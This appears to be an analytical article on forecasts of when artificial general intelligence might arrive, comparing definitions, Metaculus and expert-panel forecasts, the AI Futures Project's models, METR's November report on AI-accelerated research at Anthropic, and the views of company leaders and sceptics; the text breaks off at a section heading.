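# Will the race to build general AI or artificial life be finished within a few years? The forecasts, how they are made and how they have fared

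## What the two races are and what would count as finishing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. The companies competing to build it include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

Artificial life is a smaller and older effort. Its researchers try to build living systems from non-living parts or create them in software. The goal is a system that maintains itself, reproduces and evolves.

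The question is whether either effort will reach its goal by the end of 2029. People are asking this about AGI with new urgency in late 2026, largely because of one report. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published what four of its researchers had learned from eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) ranks this as the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm. Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that AI able to replace human AI researchers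 will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. AI companies talk in similar terms. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

Hardly anyone can check METR's figure, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, agrees that the debate badly needs more concrete evidence. The people raising the alarm are a small group, and most of them still expect the extreme outcomes in a few years rather than a few months.

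### Where the finish line is

Everyone in this argument says "AGI", and they mean quite different things by it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves unclear whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the number of jobs or wages, and whether plumbing counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's AGI mission without defining AGI. None of these could settle a bet on whether AGI has been built. This matters because the charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but without an agreed test for success,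 nobody outside can tell whether it has been met.

The Forecasting Research Institute went to the other extreme. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, of superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and of the general public. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets it out, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

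- It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, with people's 2025 performance as the yardstick.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Because LEAP's definition includes the word "every", an AI that outclasses nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but remains a middling psychotherapist would not count as AGI. The panel's experts give a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Strictly, they are forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. A footnote on the same page describes AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That sets a higher human standard but drops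 both the "every" and the limit on cost.

Metaculus, a website where anybody can enter predictions, has two questions on AGI, and both replace the grand phrases with a list of exams. One concerns "weakly general AI". In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it called for a single system able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots;
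- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

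A typical college graduate could do all this. The question closes when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. A modern chatbot can handle the SAT part. Whether the question stays open may depend less on how intelligent AI systems are than on whether anyone tests a single system on an old video game and in a chatbot contest, and announces the result.

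The other Metaculus question, about the first "general AI" rather than the first "weakly general AI", sets much harder criteria. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, as copied on a prediction market, first requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The Decoder lists the other requirements as expertise across many fields, success on demanding intelligence tests, and robotic skill such as assembling a car from a demonstration or written instructions (in the question, the car is a scale model).

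80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that that definition of AGI is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do remote office jobs or help with science and still fail because it can't do physical tasks. But none of the exams covers long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both criticisms seem right.

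The AI Futures Project defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would do with its staff. An *automated coder* exists once the company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once the company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The second milestone also requires what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" in this sense. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans has to be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the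 median professional.

These tests are useful because they track whether companies still need people, but they are hypothetical. No company will sack its engineers to settle a forecast, so somebody will have to judge what it *would* do, probably from incomplete information. A superhuman AI researcher also isn't necessarily AGI, because it might be superb at designing training runs but poor at running a hospital's finances.

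The definitions also differ on whether the system has to be public or on sale. An automated researcher could exist inside a laboratory for months before outsiders hear of it, whereas Metaculus requires a public description of the system and LEAP requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds other timelines that people conflate, including the time until AI changes something in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. A forecast of 2027 for an AI inside a company may therefore be compatible with a forecast of 2035 for a product that any firm can hire.

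### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution, that is, a set of chances spread over the possible dates. Newspapers usually print only the median date, the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. That throws away most of what someone asking about 2029 needs to know. Here are two invented forecasters, Ann and Bob, who both have a median of 2032:

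| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| Bob | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Ann thinks she knows what remains to be done and roughly how long it will take. Bob suspects that today's methods will either produce AGI soon or turn out to lack something that takes decades to find. Their forecasts would look the same if each were reported as a single date, but Bob gives AGI by the end of 2029 seven times the probability that Ann does.

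Real forecasters differ in this way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August before the METR report, gives a separate distribution for each of them for when the automated coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027, but Kokotajlo reached 90% by April 2030 and Halstead not until January 2050. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, just one month after the 2029 deadline, so he gave about a 50% chance that it would arrive in time. He reached 90% in October 2070.

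A forecaster's median can differ from the year they think most likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. Many people took *AI 2027* as a claim that everything would happen in 2027, but the post suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

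Many prominent predictions lack a resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether the event has happened. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich attached no definition, so it's unclear how anyone will mark the prediction right or wrong. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a milder form of the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but has to write a more precise test before it can estimate the probability, which it puts at around 6%.

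For this reason, charts that put many forecasters on one axis deserve some suspicion. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts from about a dozen people under one definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The author admits that applying this definition to some of them is "a bit of a stretch".

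Many AI forecasts are conditional, meaning the probability applies only if a stated assumption holds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In AI the usual assumption is that nobody slows down on purpose. For their August numbers, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

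An overall forecast can be calculated from conditional ones. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks the two situations equally likely. Her overall chance is half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to quote 60% as her forecast. The gap between 60% and 20% also doesn't measure how much a slowdown would achieve. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast, so the cases without a slowdown may include many in which progress was slow anyway.

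Forecasters base these distributions on several kinds of measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Some forecasters use a stricter success rate, such as 80%. None of these measurements defines AGI, so someone still has to decide what score, how much compute or how long a horizon would be enough.

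### One website, two answers

Metaculus offers the cleanest demonstration of how much the definition matters, because its two questions sit on the same site and draw crowds of similar size, about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. These were the community's forecasts in late October 2026:

| | A quarter of the probability falls before | Median | Three quarters falls before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
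| First general AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

The medians are a little over three years apart, and the end of 2029 falls between them. The crowd puts the chance of weakly general AI by then above 75%, but considers general AI somewhat less likely than not. A straight line between the first two dates in the general AI row gives it a chance of roughly 40%.

In late October, the crowd placed a quarter of its probability before 23 September, a date that had already passed. This is possible because, under the rules, the official date is the day the developers first described the winning system in public, even if the judges take much longer to accept it. Some forecasters presumably think that a good enough system already exists.

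These medians have shifted a lot. When 1,581 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was October 2026, about a year earlier than the September 2027 in the table. When 1,674 had answered, it was April 2027. The Decoder reported an earlier and larger shift, in which the median for general AI fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The forecasters may also not be typical of informed people, since 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually keen on AI.

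The gap between definitions also appears in a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, which produced a median of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasts in the survey also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the chance that AI would reach a milestone by a given year or for the year in which that chance would reach a given level.

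## The case that general AI arrives by 2029

Most people who expect general AI by the end of 2029 think AI will take over the work of improving AI, making the remaining progress much faster. They argue that AI models have been improving at a steady, measurable rate for years and have become especially good at programming, which makes up a large part of AI research. Once AI systems can write all the code and tell which experiments are worth running, they expect a laboratory to get through several years of research in one. Chips, data or money may eventually run short, but people who hold this view know of no limit that would take effect soon enough to prevent this acceleration.

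To set off this process, an AI only has to be good enough at AI research to help design a successor that can do the things it can't.

The claim about programming has the most support. The AI Futures Project pointed out in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's standard tasks; its author had expected about four times. But on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. The claim that coding is nearly automated is therefore much closer to the truth for work that a computer can check.

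### From trends to dates

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the most detailed forecast of this kind. In December 2025 the group released the computer model behind its 2026 forecasts, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then learns to judge which research is worth doing, and finally does all the research itself, so that each improvement helps it find the next. Forecasters enter a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. The computer simulates the future many times with different values from those ranges, and the spread of arrival dates is the forecast.

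The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. Nobody knows how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the forecasters have to estimate it from something they can observe today. Since August they have had three ways to do this.

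The original method uses time horizons. The forecaster decides how long a task an AI must be able to handle before coding counts as automated, then extends METR's trend until it reaches that length. The AI Futures Project now thinks this method has huge weaknesses. It's unclear what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a constant pace or the doubling will speed up, and the forecast date depends heavily on which they assume.

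The group now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the simple version of the calculation subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In August Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20x. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the arrival of an automated coder around May 2028.

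Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between widely differing estimates. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated the uplift in their own work at 4x on average. If Kokotajlo had started from 1.04x and changed nothing else, the calculation would have given spring 2030, just after the deadline.

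The last anchor is revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on things like profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

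The model combines the results of the three methods using weights that each forecaster sets. Coding uplift gets the most weight because it's easier to estimate how much an automated coder would speed up the work than how long its tasks would be or how much money its owner would make. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, but he had guessed the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. The group admits that it may have subconsciously chosen numbers that fit its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

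The forecasters then adjust the model's results where they distrust them. Kokotajlo adjusted them very little in August. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, and cut it to 60%.

### How the dates moved

The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline", with superintelligence now due in 2034. A large part of the change came from the group's new assumption that AI would help less in the period before coding was fully automated.

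By April 2026 the medians had moved earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, both men concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than the 5.5 months they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he required of an automated coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

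The August forecasts used better methods but gave only slightly earlier dates, including Lifland's median of January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

METR's November report on Anthropic made the assumption that had pushed the dates back in December look wrong. Lifland and colleagues take the report to imply that AI is now making AI progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

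A factor of 1.7 may not sound like much of a reason to expect superhuman researchers within about a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it might be. Her argument starts from METR's headline figure, a doubling of overall progress, and works backwards to how much faster the researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, and the growth of training compute hasn't sped up. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
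2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, the labour has to increase by the *square* of the speed-up, so by four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, and Cotra's very uncertain guess is about 10x.

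Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12x. Cotra's estimate suggests that they may not be exaggerating much, though forecasters had good reason to discount such claims, as Kokotajlo did in August. If Kokotajlo's August calculation used 10x instead of 2x, only about one doubling would remain before the automated coder arrives. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

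Her arithmetic also gives some reason to doubt that there will be an explosion. With the supply of computing power fixed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in labour. A 10x uplift doesn't show whether AI can supply extra labour that quickly.

### Six estimates, mostly from one company

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One is a deliberately simple "toy" model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought.

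| Method | What it assumes or extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
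| Davidson's toy model | Self-accelerating progress in software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027, or later with an extra condition |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the group's full model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further boost from automation, and estimates when AI would become good enough at choosing experiments. The estimate is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. This is probably the most persuasive of the six methods, because it reaches 2027 without assuming an intelligence explosion. But it depends on METR being right about the recent pace, and on research taste continuing to improve along with AI's other abilities.

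Extrapolating the employees' reports of labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think this method may be too conservative because it leaves out how automation speeds up further automation. But the employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them.

The automation method uses a chart from Anthropic that sorts the company's research and development tasks by how much of the work AI does. Extending the chart's trends gives a date of late 2027, again without allowing for automation speeding up further automation.

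Each extra point on the ECI now multiplies research speed by more than it used to, and the ECI method extrapolates the growth of this effect. If the employees' reports are accurate, the forecast is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, it is July 2027.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. A superhuman AI researcher would have to come first, so Lifland and colleagues infer a date in 2027. These estimates show how soon superintelligence could arrive if the feedback loop is strong enough, but they are not evidence that it is.

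For the filtered model, the forecasters kept their existing simulator and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months after the update came out. The date moved later when the forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2x in May, because the acceleration since then looked less steep.

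This approach would be right if the model were basically sound but had the wrong settings. But the model gave the actual result a chance of under 4%, which might mean that it is wrong in some deeper way. The surviving futures may then have matched METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. February 2027 therefore deserves less trust than the later dates, even though it comes from the most elaborate method.

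Several of the six results share methods or sources, so they don't amount to six independent confirmations. The research taste method and the filtered model have much of their method in common, and both assume METR is right about how fast Anthropic has been improving. The labour uplift method and one version of the ECI method use the same employees' reports. The automation chart doesn't use those reports, but Anthropic made it too. If Anthropic's internal measurements overstate how good its models are, or if its employees are too enthusiastic, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

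Overall, the group forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, based on all of this and their own judgement. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They wrote the post quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

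This forecast runs only to the end of 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive that year, it would have at least two years to help produce AGI before the end of 2029. That's probably enough time, but even the group doesn't treat it as certain. In his August calculations, Halstead capped the time from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts at everything, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap at all.

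### The company leaders

Company leaders are often vaguer about dates than their reputations suggest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) says the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That would be by about April 2030, a few months after the deadline used here.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei talks about "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI as able as the best human experts. In Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to the podcast's introduction, he thinks the geniuses are just a few years away. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that he allowed for their arrival as early as 2026,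 but his 90% probability was for arrival within ten years. Someone could accept that ten-year forecast and still think AGI by 2029 unlikely.

OpenAI has a narrower target, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman discussed this internal goal in October 2025 and added that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The company's leaders perhaps think the target is possible, but by setting it they haven't claimed that success is more likely than not.

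According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors, which then do the same. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already improving Google's training and release speed and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. Neither man gave a date for AGI in these remarks.

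All these people stand to gain if investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is close, but they also see models that nobody outside has used. The AI Futures Project pointed out in April that if nobody at the AI companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it wouldn't happen. So when some of the companies' researchers do expect one, that must count at least a little as evidence that it will.

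A company's spending is one test of whether it believes its own forecasts. Zvi thought that Anthropic's spending on computing power didn't fully reflect Amodei's optimism. A reasonable defence is that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by buying too much capacity too early. A company could be this cautious and still expect the geniuses within a few years, if it were very unsure which year, but its caution would be harder to reconcile with confidence in a particular date.

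According to Cotra, Anthropic also wrote in its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. The claim may well appeal to investors, but a company can be sued for misleading statements in an S-1, so it deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast.

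### The researchers who changed their minds, and the replies

The November shift went well beyond one forecasting group. Lifland said his own median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, had already said in October, before the report came out, that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

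Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In a series of lectures in November, he argued that capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automated AI research (Christiano, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, which means he still thinks it more likely than not that it won't. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself, and he wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms at the frontier, so it's hard to see his forecast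 as a sales pitch.

The podcast also raised the question of why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. This matters for the AI Futures forecast too, which used revenue as one of its three anchors in August but didn't extrapolate it in any of its six methods in November. Revenue growth may be slowing for reasons consistent with faster progress, for example because the best models are still inside the laboratories, where they earn nothing. But it's a pity that the update left out the only anchor based on what customers pay.

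Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. His disagreement is mild, since his view still makes a superhuman AI researcher by 2029 likely. His main complaint is that people were slow to change their forecasts, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their work was speeding up, and that some are now changing them too much. He also points out that, with exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

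Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious than the November update, which borrowed his toy model. He agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, and that AI is moving towards it more quickly than he had thought, but he is much less sure what would happen afterwards. A shortage of computing power for experiments might limit what the extra research labour could achieve. He reads METR's findings as evidence against the most extreme version of this, in which more labour barely helps at all unless computing power grows faster too. They don't rule out a version he finds more plausible, in which computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their value only at larger scales of training, which would hold back a laboratory that couldn't increase its scale. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve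 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The weakest part of the case for superintelligence in 2027 is the claim that no known limit would slow progress soon enough to prevent it. The case for AGI by the end of 2029 depends less on that claim. Davidson notes that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. If progress were capped at several times today's pace, 2028 and 2029 would still contain many years of progress at the current rate. A limit would delay AGI past 2029 only if it were much tighter than the one he has in mind, or if full automation came late.

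General AI might well come late if success on tests overstates what AI can do at work. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employ AI internally, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His criticism applies most to the time horizon anchor, which the AI Futures Project had already come to distrust. It is less relevant to the November estimates, because the group that expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 is looking mostly at Anthropic. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

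## The case that it takes a decade or more

A technology can look nearly finished for decades. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving van in 1986, and by 2014 a Google car could take a passenger around Palo Alto without a mistake, but in 2026 most people still can't hail a driverless taxi where they live. A chart of how far the cars could go without human help would have risen for most of those years, but it wouldn't have shown how many strange situations the engineers still had to deal with.

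Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later spent five years leading self-driving AI work at Tesla, thinks general AI will develop the same way. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was about a decade off. He bases this partly on what he calls the "march of nines". Raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does each further nine. By that rule, a product that has to work 99.99% of the time is only a quarter finished when it works 90% of the time, which is roughly when demonstrations start to look impressive.

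Karpathy also listed things that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) couldn't do. They didn't keep learning from their work, were clumsy at operating a computer, and weren't intelligent enough to do a real job unsupervised. He thought researchers would solve all of these problems, but that it would take about ten years, an estimate based on intuition from some fifteen years in the field rather than on a calculation.

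Some of the list is now out of date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that research staff at leading AI companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding, though GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The comparison with cars is also imperfect. A car that makes one bad mistake in a thousand journeys may kill somebody, whereas a laboratory can run unreliable code, watch it fail and try again. Self-driving cars also never helped to design better self-driving cars. Still, the march of nines seems to describe well the gap between a useful research assistant and full AGI, which people would have to trust with their contracts and tax returns.

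Definitions that require AI to reach a standard in every occupation they cover, such as LEAP's, take longer to meet because the hardest occupation sets the date. Suppose there are 200 non-physical occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of reaching the standard in each by some date. If those chances were independent, the chance of reaching it in all 200 would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. They aren't really independent. Many of AI's weaknesses might have one cause, such as not learning on the job, and a single discovery could then fix them all. But anyone who concludes from AI's skill at programming that it will soon master psychotherapy is assuming such a link, even though a computer can check a program but not a course of therapy.

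Progress might also slow down. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, mainly because the latest gains rely on methods whose computing costs climb very steeply. The international committee that reviews the field every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) also sees obstacles. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), which summarises the committee's latest report, building AI with ever more data and computing power is running into limits on both. Ord's forecast doesn't give a date for AGI. METR's report on Anthropic hardly suggests that a slowdown has begun, but that doesn't refute Ord, whose forecast starts in 2027. The AI100 committee admits that few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today.

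### How a panel gets to 2050

These are all reasons to expect delay, but it's hard to say how many years each will add. One way to get a date is to ask many people who know different parts of the problem and take the median answer. An economist may think of costs, a policy researcher of regulation, and a computer scientist of some ability that AI lacks, so together they are less likely than a single modeller to overlook an obstacle that takes ten years to overcome.

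LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, began in 2025 with members including AI scientists, people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In each round, members give probabilities or dates and explain their reasons in writing. The institute then reports the median answer for each group, which stops extreme answers from dominating. Somebody who answers 2300 pulls the median no further than somebody who answers 2051.

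Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening and, on that assumption, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and on the same assumption a 50% chance by 2047.

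These dates are all conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the panel's overall forecast is later than 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, which is roughly the overall chance that the median expert gives AGI by 2050. If the probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. The same sum gives about 20% by 2039, and the chance by the end of 2029 must be a good deal lower than that. (This is only approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.)

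The institute has itself confused predictions of what the panel will say with predictions of what will happen. In an earlier round, it asked what share of panelists would eventually judge progress by 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid. It reported the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

Another question in the spring survey may help explain why the experts' dates are so late. The experts expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. So the median expert expects AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before the panel agrees that AGI exists. The AI Futures Project forecasts a much shorter gap because it expects automated research to speed up progress. Somebody who doubts that, or who takes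 the word "every" literally, can accept the same trend in programming and still expect AGI in 2050.

The panel's experts also disagreed a great deal, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts were for much slower progress than laboratory leaders predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

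### Do the panelists keep up?

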